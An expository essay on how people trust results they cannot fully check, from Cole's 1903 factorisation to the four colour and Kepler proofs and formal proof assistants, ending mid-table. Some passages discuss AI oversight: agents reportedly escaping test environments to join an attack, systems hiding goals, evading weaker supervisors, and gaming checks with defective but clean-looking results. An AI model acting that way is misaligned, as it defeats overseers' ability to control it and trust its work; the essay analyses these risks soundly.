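# Trusting results humans cannot fully check in mathematics and engineering

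## What it means to accept a result nobody has fully checked

Mathematicians and engineers often rely on results that no single person has checked from beginning to end. Mathematicians accept the four colour theorem, for example, although part of its proof is a computer calculation too long to do by hand. Under a standard called DO-178C, aviation authorities approve airliner software that no one engineer understands as a whole. In place of full understanding, people rely on the opinions of expert reviewers, proofs that a program checks line by line, records of how a product was designed and tested, and years of service without an accident. Any of these can fail, and each supports some claims much better than others.

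AI systems now produce unchecked results faster than people can read them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that were given a field of research and told to make progress. Within weeks they had produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes, 1,699 pages in all. Reviewing it would take one person more than seven months at three working days per item, which the two researchers think is probably too few. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they do not claim that the rest is correct. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu (2025) worries that mathematicians will end up rubber-stamping lists of machine proofs they can no longer understand.

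### Finding and checking

Some results cost a great deal to find and almost nothing to check. The standard example is a factorisation that the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented to the American Mathematical Society on 31 October 1903:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm this in a few minutes, but finding the factors was much harder. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, explains that he first collected small "quadratic remainders", the remainders that square numbers leave on division by 2^67 − 1. Each one rules out about half of the possible factors. He used them to sift the first sixteen million natural numbers and found no factor. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which factors into (x − y)(x + y). In this search, each prime remainder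 left only about a quarter of the possible values of x. He found 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783², which gives the two factors above.

According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole told the mathematician E. T. Bell in 1911 that the search had taken "three years of Sundays". Bell, a former student of Cole's, is also the source of a well-known story, retold in ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016), that Cole gave the lecture without speaking and just did the multiplication on the blackboard. Shreevatsa's *How Cole factored 2^67*, a close commentary on the paper, advises some caution about Bell's version. Readers have to rely on Bell for how long the search took, but they can check the factors themselves by multiplying them.

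That was the real advance, because mathematicians already had reason to think that 2^67 − 1 was composite (that it had factors other than 1 and itself). The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced that it was, apparently after using a test that shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors. As shreevatsa points out, accepting his verdict meant trusting that he had made no slip in a long calculation. Cole's paper reports that Lucas had also declared 2^89 − 1 composite, but an amateur, Ralph Ernest Powers, showed in 1911 that it is prime. Until somebody redid the work, nobody could tell from the announcements which one was correct. Computer scientists use the term *certificate* for extra data, like Cole's, that make an answer easy to check.

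Even so, the multiplication does not prove Cole's further claim that both factors are prime. His evidence for that was his search for divisors, which had found none up to sixteen million. If either factor split further, one of the pieces would be smaller than 900,000, so the search would have found it. But this argument holds only if he made no mistake in the search, and a reader cannot check that by multiplying two numbers. Cole had faced a similar problem as a reader. He thought Paul Seelhoff's published proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory", and verified the result with his own computation.

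Better methods and machines have since made factors easier to find. Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that in 1970 mathematicians could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers. By 1994 they had factored a 129-digit number, a task estimated in 1976 to take 40 quadrillion years. Checking the factors still takes one multiplication, and the checker does not need to know how they were found or whether a person or a machine found them.

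Most claims come with no such check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, gives ordinary examples: whether an exponential or a logistic law better describes a growth process, whether a boundary condition was appropriate, and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. The paper argues that a person needs roughly the competence to have done the work, and often more, to judge these questions.

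### What "checked" can mean

People use the word "checked" for at least three things, and they give very different grounds for trust.

Somebody may have read the argument and agreed with each step. This works well for short proofs, but for long ones there is a worry, going back to David Hume, that small chances of error add up. If each step independently has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, the chance that all *n* steps are sound is 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at about 693 steps. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) uses the figure to raise the difficulty that if mathematicians believed theorems only by adding up steps, they would have less reason to trust a long proof than many everyday beliefs. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them invalidates the proof, so it is better as a warning about length than as an estimate of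 how many theorems are false.

Alternatively, somebody may have carried out a procedure that would have exposed an error. Multiplying Cole's factors is one such procedure, and a person can do it without knowing what a quadratic remainder is. The value of such a procedure depends on which errors it would catch. A bookkeeper who checks that two columns balance will notice a mistyped figure in one of them, but not a payment that a colleague entered twice in both.

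Very often, "checked" means only that one person relies on others who did the checking. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) named this reliance and described its structure, in which B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. B's reasons concern A, particularly whether A carried out the necessary inquiry. B may be unable to repeat that inquiry or even understand it. Hardwig thinks B can still be rational in believing A, but he insists that a chain of such trust must end with someone who has the evidence.

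Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then looked through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects the claim that a person relying on an expert has no evidence. On the more usual view, an expert's word is evidence. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, since Hardwig remarks in a footnote that most of his argument needs only the premise that the person's reasons depend on the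 expert's.

Mathematicians accept results they haven't checked more often than outsiders might expect. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) observes that a mathematician often has to form a belief about a result without access to its proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work requires, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

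### Some terms

A *specification* is the exact statement of what someone must prove or what a system must do. A customer who orders a kitchen worktop writes one by giving the joiner the measurements. If the customer measured the wall wrongly, the worktop will not fit even if the joiner follows the order to the millimetre. Proofs carry the same risk. A proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking proofs in a fixed logic, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not, as Gusev and Bernal Neira stress, that the statement expresses what the accompanying paper claims.

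The *checker* is the person or program that decides whether the work meets the specification, like a clerk who compares a passport photograph with the printed rules.

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what people take it to mean. Someone weighing flour for a cake trusts the scale, its zero setting and the quantities in the recipe. The checker is also part of the trusted base, and checkers have faults. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agents that built a program to check certificates for 289 optimisation problems and reported success on 269. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the repair, only 188 of the old records passed, and a fresh run then certified 203. Nobody showed any of the withdrawn bounds to be false, but their certificates had not justified them.

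*Independent checking* means checking by people or programs separate from those that produced the work. Diversity Reading List's *epistemic dependence* summarises an argument by Andersen and colleagues that a mathematician who relies on a proof she hasn't read gains a good deal by first requiring that several experts have checked it. How much she gains depends on whether the experts make different mistakes. For example, two friends who each add up a restaurant bill from the same misprinted menu will get the same wrong total.

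Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be equivalent to about two independent votes. If nine reviewers each independently missed one error in five, all nine would miss the same error about once in two million cases. With two reviewers, it would happen once in twenty-five. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents an economic model of AI systems checking other AI systems. In this model, when the checker and worker share the same weaknesses, the measured share of verified work can hold steady while actual reliability falls.

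An *adversarial producer* is a person or system that searches for whatever passes the check, whether or not it is correct. One example is a counterfeiter who buys the same detector as the local shop and adjusts his ink until the detector accepts a note. The producer need not be malicious. A pupil who discovers that the examiner reads only the first and last paragraphs, and puts all his effort there, creates the same problem. An AI system can too, if its training rewarded it for passing a test.

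A check that stops 99 of every 100 bad submissions may be good enough for honest mistakes. But it will almost certainly fail against a producer who wants a bad result accepted and can submit a thousand different attempts, learning each time whether the attempt passed.

### What one might certify about an AI system

A particular answer is the simplest thing to certify. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. The proof assistant Lean then checked a formal version. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, mathematicians were still reviewing the result, including whether the formal statement matches the mathematical claim. They can complete that review without forming an opinion of the agents that produced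 the proof.

A different aim is to certify a limit on behaviour, for instance that a system will never open a connection outside its test environment. This claim covers everything the system might do, including in situations nobody has seen yet, so no single output can establish it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environments during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If those agents had also written a correct proof, checking it would have established that the proof was correct, but not that the agents would stay isolated.

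The hardest thing to certify is how a system reasons and to what end, including whether it pursues the goal its owners gave it and would keep doing so. Two systems could give the same answers and respect the same limits for years while one worked towards something else and waited for an opportunity. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) examines the limits on certifying that a system keeps its goal, starting from Alan Turing's work on logic. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, is more pessimistic. It argues that a supervisor of a strictly weaker class than the system can inspect only a bounded part of the system's behaviour, and that the system can provably evade the supervisor. The argument extends Rice's theorem, a classical result about what no general procedure can decide for every program. Such results leave open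 whether engineers could prove something useful about one particular system, especially one designed with the proof in mind.

### When the system is more capable than its certifiers

Hardwig's layman cannot redo the expert's work, but the expert's peers can check it. Hardwig allows that a layman may sometimes refuse to defer because the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. He says such things matter less among peers, because they can test one another's arguments and will expose the culprit. An AI system more capable than everyone who might certify it has no human peers to do this, so people who rely on it lack a protection that Hardwig's layman has.

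The certifiers could use a second AI system to supervise the first, but then somebody has to certify the second. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that this regress never ends. If the two systems also share weaknesses, the second adds little assurance even where it is honest.

The system may also be better than its certifiers at predicting what will pass their checks, because human reviewers have habits that a capable system can learn. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent can release a clean-looking result whose defect is invisible at the point where a person signs it off. It also warns that reviewers may adopt the agent's framing of a problem instead of testing it. It supports the second warning with a behavioural study by Naito and Shirado, in which people who treated an AI as an authority on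 the future gave up guaranteed rewards, and kept doing so even when its predictions failed. The participants were not reviewing research, so applying the finding to reviewers is only a reasonable guess.

None of this affects Cole's multiplication. An easy check works just as well when whoever produced the answer is far cleverer than the person checking it, which is much of why formal proofs and certificates are interesting. Where no easy check exists, one proposal is for people to review something else. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) accepts that reviewers will not be able to judge every change that a system far cleverer than they are makes to a program. It argues that they can still judge the decisions and contracts against which machines check those changes, because these are short, stable and far fewer. The paper presents this as opinion. If it is right, much depends on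 the specification and on people noticing when it does not match what they meant.

### Four questions to ask of any evidence

Accepting a result means accepting a specific claim. "The software is safe" is a broader claim than "the software meets these 400 written requirements," but people often treat evidence for the second as evidence for the first.

What a reader must trust depends on the result. Accepting Cole's factors requires trusting only the digits on the page and one's own arithmetic, while accepting a physics result with 99 authors requires trusting most of them.

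Evidence is stronger if it holds even when its producer is trying to deceive. Two whole numbers that multiply to 2^67 − 1 are factors of it, no matter who supplied them or why. A long record of good conduct is weaker in this respect, because a system that expects to be judged on its record has a reason to keep it clean.

Before anyone can check a result, someone has to state precisely what it claims. Verification depends on what *The Ineliminable Anchor* calls reference information, which is something to compare the result with. For a factorisation, this is the original number. For a goal such as safety, it is whatever the system's owners want, which they have seldom written down in a form that a checker could use. The owners also have to fix the standard independently of the system, because every system would pass if "safe" could mean whatever the system does.

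## Expert review and repeated computation in mathematics

When a proof has no check as easy as Cole's multiplication, mathematicians rely on expert readers and on repeating any long calculation. They checked the proofs of the four colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the classification of the finite simple groups this way. All three proofs were too long for most mathematicians to read, and the checkers missed something in each.

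### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved this in 1976, 124 years after Francis Guthrie first asked about it.

Appel and Haken start by supposing that some maps need five colours, and consider one with the fewest countries. They call a small arrangement of countries (a *configuration*) *reducible* if there is a way to show that it cannot occur in this smallest map. They call a set of configurations *unavoidable* if every map must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest five-colour map would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in it.

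A country with three neighbours is a simple example of a reducible configuration. Merging it with one of its neighbours gives a map with one country fewer, so four colours suffice for that map. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves the fourth free for it.

The London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof along these lines in 1879. He correctly showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, and his arguments for two, three and four neighbours were sound. For five neighbours he swapped colours along two chains of countries at once, but the two swaps can interfere with each other. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake eleven years later. Appel and Haken repaired this last case by using nearly 1,500 larger configurations in place of the single country with five neighbours.

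To show that their set was unavoidable, they used *discharging*, a method introduced by the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. Give every country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. In the maps that matter for the proof, three countries meet at each corner. If there are *V* countries (counting the outside as one) and *E* borders, Euler's formula then gives *E* = 3*V* − 6. Each border adds one neighbour to two countries, so the total charge is

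6*V* − 2*E* = 6*V* − 2(3*V* − 6) = 12.

The next step is to move charge between countries according to fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country must end with a positive charge. A list of all the surroundings in which this can happen is an unavoidable set. For example, under one rule, each country with five neighbours gives 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more. A country with five neighbours gives away all its charge if they all have seven or more, so it stays positive only if it touches a country with five or six. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of them have five neighbours, and then two of those six must touch. Countries with eight or more neighbours never receive enough charge to become positive. Every map therefore contains either two touching countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five touching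 one with six.

Neither of these is reducible. Appel and Haken changed the rules about 500 times, until every configuration on the resulting list was reducible. According to the encyclopaedia article *Four color theorem*, the list had 1,834 configurations, which they later cut to 1,482.

The reducibility half of the four-colour proof required a computer. The program considered the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each configuration. Thomas points out in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that a ring of fourteen has almost 200,000. The work took about 1,200 hours on three computers. The discharging half, done by hand, involved about 10,000 neighbourhoods. The journal's referees used the authors' complete notes to check the discharging and ran an independent program to check the reducibility.

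The best-known error in Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem was in the discharging, the half that people had checked by hand, and not in the computer work that many mathematicians distrusted. Ulrich Schmidt, a student at RWTH Aachen, spent a year checking the discharging for his master's thesis. He got through about 40 per cent of it and found the error, which Appel and Haken corrected in a book in 1989. They had admitted in 1986, in a passage that Thomas quotes, that few mathematicians had read their papers "in any detail". The papers came with 400 pages of microfiche.

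A post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, *the four color theorem* (2009), recalls Haken saying that if one of the configurations in the proof's list turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find another to replace it. This offers some reassurance about isolated mistakes in the list, but replacing a configuration would not help if the definition of reducibility or the program that tested it were wrong.

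### A second proof, and what recomputation adds

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas decided to find out for themselves whether the four-colour theorem was true. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994), they explain that they tried to read the original proof and soon gave up. Checking reducibility alone, which they considered the less controversial half, would have meant entering about 1,400 graphs into a computer by hand. They spent a year making their own proof instead.

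The proof of the four-color theorem by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas follows the same plan as Appel and Haken's original, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. Reducibility still requires a computer. They wrote the unavoidability half in a formal language, in about 13,000 lines that a person could check in a few months and a computer in a few minutes. They also published the programs. Two of Thomas's students then verified the computer work. Tom Fowler checked the reducibility half, and Christopher Heckman wrote his own version of the unavoidability half in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of Bojan Mohar, confirmed the result with independent programs for both halves.

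How much a recomputation adds depends on what the person changes. Running the same program on another machine can expose a hardware fault, and using another compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can expose a compiler fault. A program written from scratch can also expose a programming mistake, unless its author makes the same one. Thomas concedes that nobody had proved the compiler or the hardware correct, but argues that a fault giving the same wrong answer on every system is far less likely than a human slip in the same amount of case-checking. His argument seems right about random faults, and fairly persuasive about programming mistakes because three people wrote or checked code separately.

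But all of these programs check conditions that the mathematicians specified. If the paper misstated which configurations count as reducible, three correct programs would produce the same wrong list. A proof with partly independent mathematics gives some protection against this. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) presents a set of 2,822 configurations that needs only the simplest kind of reducibility. This avoids a delicate step in both earlier proofs, which replace part of the map with a smaller piece and must show that the replacement is safe. However, Steinberger checked the set with slightly modified versions of Robertson and colleagues' programs, so a fault in those programs could affect both proofs.

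### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of this claim, known as the Kepler conjecture, in August 1998.

Hales and Ferguson reduced the problem to a single ball and its close neighbours, and recorded the possible arrangements of neighbours as graphs. One program listed every graph that might belong to a counterexample. Another ruled these graphs out by solving about 100,000 linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. Both steps relied on roughly a thousand inequalities, which a third set of programs verified. The two men wrote separate versions of the code for the inequalities to compare results.

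The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review went on for years, "until the referees became exhausted and quit." Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported in 2003 that the referees were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

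The referees gave the figure of 99 per cent to express their confidence in the proof, and did not calculate it. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, by Hales, Harrison and colleagues, quotes the editors of the 2006 issue on the reviewing, most of which took place in a seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest over three years. The reviewers found specific assertions "essentially correct in every case tested", but the editors doubted that people could check every step reliably.

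Spot checks like these are good evidence that errors are rare, but much weaker evidence that there are none, which is what a proof requires. If exactly one of a thousand inequalities is false and a referee tests a hundred at random, the referee will miss the false one nine times out of ten.

The *Annals* also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Referees would check the human part of a proof in the usual way. The computer part "may not be checked line-by-line", and referees would look instead at what the authors had done to avoid errors. The policy's examples included controlling rounding with interval arithmetic (calculating with ranges certain to contain the true value), writing code that an interested person can follow, and repeating calculations.

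Hales's proof did well on some of these points, since it used interval arithmetic and two people programmed the inequalities separately. It did badly on others. Hales and colleagues count well over 50,000 lines in Hales's own code and 137,000 in Ferguson's, compared with under 3,000 for Robertson and colleagues' proof. Hales's programs changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and the authors had often optimised the programs without explaining how. The referees gave only "a passing glance" to the Java program that listed the graphs.

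A later machine-checked version of the list showed that that program had missed nothing, although the original list contained 5,128 graphs where 2,771 were enough. The gap was in the published text, which had not fully justified a simplifying assumption about the shapes of certain regions. Hales's team found this while preparing a more detailed version for the formal proof it completed in 2014, and supplied the missing argument.

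### The finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the ones from which all other finite groups are built, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem places each finite simple group in one of a few infinite families or among 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. People wrote the proof almost entirely by hand rather than by computer, and it runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors.

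Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort to classify the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that it was complete. He was mistaken about one large case, the *quasithin* groups. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them but had neither finished nor published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the quasithin case in two volumes, totaling about 1,200 pages, published in 2004. In an interview around that time, Jean-Pierre Serre recalled that whenever he had asked specialists about the gap, they told him it was just something nobody had written up, which to him was the same as a gap.

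For about twenty years, mathematicians used a theorem whose proof was missing a part longer than many books. Hardwig requires a chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence, but nobody had all the evidence for the quasithin groups. To find the gap, somebody had to compare the list of cases with the list of finished proofs. Reading the published articles more carefully would not have helped much, since each could be correct on its own.

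A smaller omission in the classification lasted longer, until Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled the gap in 2008. Mathematicians had miscalculated a quantity called the Schur multiplier for the sporadic group M22 more than once, and so had left out a case.

### Tymoczko and his critics

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He described proofs as convincing to mathematicians, surveyable (a person can go through them from beginning to end) and formalisable (somebody could in principle write them out in a formal logic). The four colour proof convinced most mathematicians, and he accepted that a formal version probably existed. But nobody could survey the reducibility half. People believed it because of a successful computer run, which Tymoczko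 compared to an experiment. He concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem know it partly from experience.

Tymoczko told a story about a Martian genius named Simon. At first Simon proves his theorems in the ordinary way. Later he announces that he has verified a result and that the proof is too long to include, and the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form. The important difference is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

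Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, Appel and Haken had introduced a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof.

In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that relying on a computer involves beliefs from experience, but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation, whether by computer or by hand, has to believe that the method is sound, that the program carries it out, that whoever or whatever ran the program made no mistakes, and that the reported result is the one obtained. Cole relied on beliefs of this kind when he trusted his own search through sixteen million numbers.

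Tyler Burge disagreed with both sides about the role of experience. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he argued that people are entitled to believe what an apparently rational source tells them unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that this can extend to computers. A student may have to hear a teacher to learn a theorem, but what she hears need not be part of her justification for believing it. Similarly, someone who learns a theorem from a computer might know it *a priori*, without relying on experience as evidence.

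The classification of the finite simple groups seems to me to support Detlefsen and Luker, if the question is about computers in particular. People wrote the proof, hardly anyone could survey it, and mathematicians accepted it on evidence about other mathematicians.

That evidence was wrong about the quasithin case. Teller's distinction also holds, but it doesn't settle how good a given check is. Burge's entitlement helps least with the hard cases, because it lapses once there is a reason for doubt. The history of false proofs of the four colour problem was one such reason, and an AI system that learned to produce whatever passes a check would give its users a stronger one. Such a system would be much like Simon, and Tymoczko's demand for evidence of reliability applies to it even if he was wrong about the meaning of "proof".

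### Reading, use and reuse

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave a different account of why people believe theorems. They argued that a written proof does very little by itself to establish a theorem. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it, generalise it and use the theorem in their own work. People gradually come to believe a theorem that survives this process. The three noted that most theorems never get so much attention.

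"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's work, though each had every reason to look for one. A third group then produced another proof, which agreed with the Americans. This new derivation gave the first good evidence of which proof contained the error, after careful reading by motivated experts had failed to find it.

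They criticized program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that software meets its specification. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to a verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read such a proof, discuss it over coffee or use it to prove something else, so they thought people could not come to believe it the way they believe a theorem. De Millo and Lipton returned to the subject in 2026, when AI systems were writing proofs.

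The argument is strong against proofs that nobody looks at, but the history of the four colour theorem shows that mathematicians can study and build on computer proofs too. Fowler extended the reducibility computation to prove a more general result, and Steinberger reused the programs for a new proof. The code was short and public, which helped. Length and tedium put readers off whether a person or a computer produced the proof. Hales and Ferguson's much larger code was read far less, and so was Appel and Haken's microfiche, although people had produced most of it by hand.

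Mathematicians checking each other's work are most likely to find errors when they need the details of a proof. Heawood found Kempe's error while working on the problem himself, and Hales's team found the gap in his text when they rewrote the argument for a machine. Earlier, while working on the Kepler conjecture, Hales had published explicit counterexamples to a proof that Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed around 1990. By contrast, Peter Guthrie Tait's false proof of the four colour theorem, published in 1880, stood until 1891, and the quasithin gap stayed open for two decades while mathematicians used the classification theorem without needing that part of its proof.

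In most of these cases the theorem was true even though the proof was faulty. Kempe was right that four colours suffice, and the repairs to the other proofs did not change their conclusions. This may be partly because experts had good independent reasons to expect these results, and because the authors were honestly trying to get them right. Neither would protect a reader from an adversarial producer, who could look for a false statement with a convincing proof and put the error in the pages that referees are least likely to read.

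## Formal proofs checked by a small program

A program can check every step of a long proof, which a tired referee cannot, but somebody must first write the proof in a form the program can process. Hales and colleagues define a formal proof as one in which a computer has checked every inference back to the axioms of mathematics, including steps that any mathematician would call obvious. To produce one, people fill in whatever the ordinary proof leaves to the reader, then transcribe the result into a proof assistant such as Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq).

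### From a statement to a theorem

A formal proof begins with a statement in a fixed logic, a precise language with a short list of axioms and rules of inference. HOL Light's logic has ten basic rules and three axioms. One axiom provides an infinite set, another makes two functions equal if they give the same output for every input, and the third is the axiom of choice.

Somebody then has to find a proof, but hardly anyone writes out each inference by hand. Users call *tactics*, programs that carry out a common kind of argument, such as simplifying an equation or looking up a suitable theorem in a library. They can also use separate theorem-proving programs or AI models. None of these tools has to be reliable. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which reports a theorem proved in Lean, explains that the kernel will reject any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

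Only the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, accepts or rejects proofs. In HOL Light it is a few hundred lines long. It applies the same rules whether a person, a tactic or a language model found the proof. In Lean, a program called the *elaborator* first translates what users write into the kernel's much plainer language. A mistake in the elaborator can produce a bad proof, but the kernel still checks it.

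### One small proof in two designs

The statement "A and B implies B and A" is written in symbols as A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A, where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". Proof assistants check statements like this in one of two main ways.

HOL Light and Isabelle follow the *LCF* design, named after a system that Michael Gordon, Robin Milner and Christopher Wadsworth described in 1979. Theorems are a special type of data, and only the kernel's functions can create data of that type. Each function carries out one rule of inference. A proof is a series of calls to these functions:

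1. Assume A ∧ B. The kernel returns "A ∧ B follows from A ∧ B".
2. Take the right half. It returns "B follows from A ∧ B".
3. Take the left half. It returns "A follows from A ∧ B".
4. Join the last two results, with B first. It returns "B ∧ A follows from A ∧ B".
5. Turn the assumption into a condition. It returns "A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A", which no longer depends on any assumption.

At each step the kernel receives a request for a rule, along with any earlier theorems the rule needs, and returns a new theorem or an error. A faulty tactic can ask for the wrong rule, but it has no other way to make a theorem. HOL Light relies on its programming language, OCaml, to enforce this restriction, so OCaml is part of the trusted base. (HOL Light's rules for "and" are themselves short programs that call the ten basic rules, so its kernel would carry out more than five steps.)

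Coq and Lean follow a design named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, in which the complete proof is an object that people can store. It uses a correspondence between proofs and programs, set out by Gonthier, in *Formal Proof* (2008). A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A is therefore a function that swaps the two halves of a pair:

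fun u : A ∧ B ↦ ⟨u.2, u.1⟩

The kernel receives this line and the statement the line is supposed to prove. Since u is a proof of A ∧ B, its second half u.2 proves B and its first half u.1 proves A. The new pair therefore proves B ∧ A, and the whole function proves A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A, as claimed. If an AI model submitted the unswapped pair ⟨u.1, u.2⟩ instead, the kernel would compute that the function proves only A ∧ B ⇒ A ∧ B, and reject it.

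Anyone can recheck a stored proof object with a different program, including one written by someone who distrusts the original checker. LCF systems do not normally store the proof steps, but users can modify these systems to record a proof and replay it elsewhere.

Coq's proof objects leave out calculations. Its kernel treats 2 + 2 and 4 as two ways of writing the same number, so the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is that 4 equals itself. This keeps proofs short even when the calculation is very long. But anyone who rechecks the proof has to repeat the calculation and trust the program that does it.

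### The four colour theorem in Coq

In 2000 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research and his collaborators set out to prove that part of the program in Robertson and colleagues' proof of the four colour theorem was correct. They succeeded, but then had to consider whether their specification of the program was right. The only solution they saw was to formalise the whole theorem, which they finished doing in 2005.

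This also protected the proof against a wrong definition of reducibility, an error that independent programs cannot detect. Gonthier's proof uses reducibility only as a step towards the four-colour theorem. If the definition were wrong in a way that mattered, the proof could not reach the theorem, so readers don't need to check that definition.

Gonthier used Robertson and colleagues' configurations. He wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved in Coq that a positive answer is always right. Coq then ran the program on each configuration. A large configuration can involve 20 million cases, but its formal proof is only a few commands long. They apply the general result, run the calculation, and confirm that the answer is "true".

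The whole proof has about 60,000 lines. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* says a reader can confirm that the proof establishes the right theorem by reviewing only the final statement, the roughly 30 lines that define maps and colourings, and the roughly 200 lines that define the real numbers.

Those lines need careful reading. Two regions count as adjacent only if they touch somewhere other than a corner, which is a point where at least three regions meet. Without this exception, four squares meeting at a point would all be adjacent to one another, and the area outside them would need a fifth colour. Each region must also be in one piece, because a map of empires with scattered territories can need more than four colours. Leaving out either condition would make the statement false, so nobody could prove it in a sound system. It would be more dangerous to define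 a map in a way that excluded some real maps, because the theorem would be easier to prove and Coq would give no warning.

Gonthier also had to guard against bad axioms. He proved the theorem for any number system that satisfies a list of axioms for the real numbers. If those axioms had contradicted one another, no such system would exist and the theorem would have been vacuously true. He therefore built a system that satisfies them and proved that it is essentially the only one. He did not use the axioms in Coq's standard library because he doubted that one of them was consistent with the logic of that version of Coq.

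### Flyspeck

Thomas Hales announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He called the project Flyspeck, from the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". The Flyspeck team announced the proof's completion on 10 August 2014. Hales estimated in a later retrospective that the project took 20 person-years and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts.

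The formal statement describes a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set of their centres, no two of which are less than 2 apart. For every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1,

number of centres within distance *r* of the origin ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*².

Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4π*r*³/3, so dividing both sides by *r*³ gives the share of the container that the balls fill, ignoring the parts of balls that stick out at the edge. This share is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, and *c*/*r* approaches zero as the container grows. Hales chose this wording to avoid mentioning volume or density, which leaves readers with fewer definitions to check.

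The proof has an ordinary mathematical part and three large calculations. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, give their sizes and running times:

| Part | Size | Processor time | System |
|---|---|---|---|
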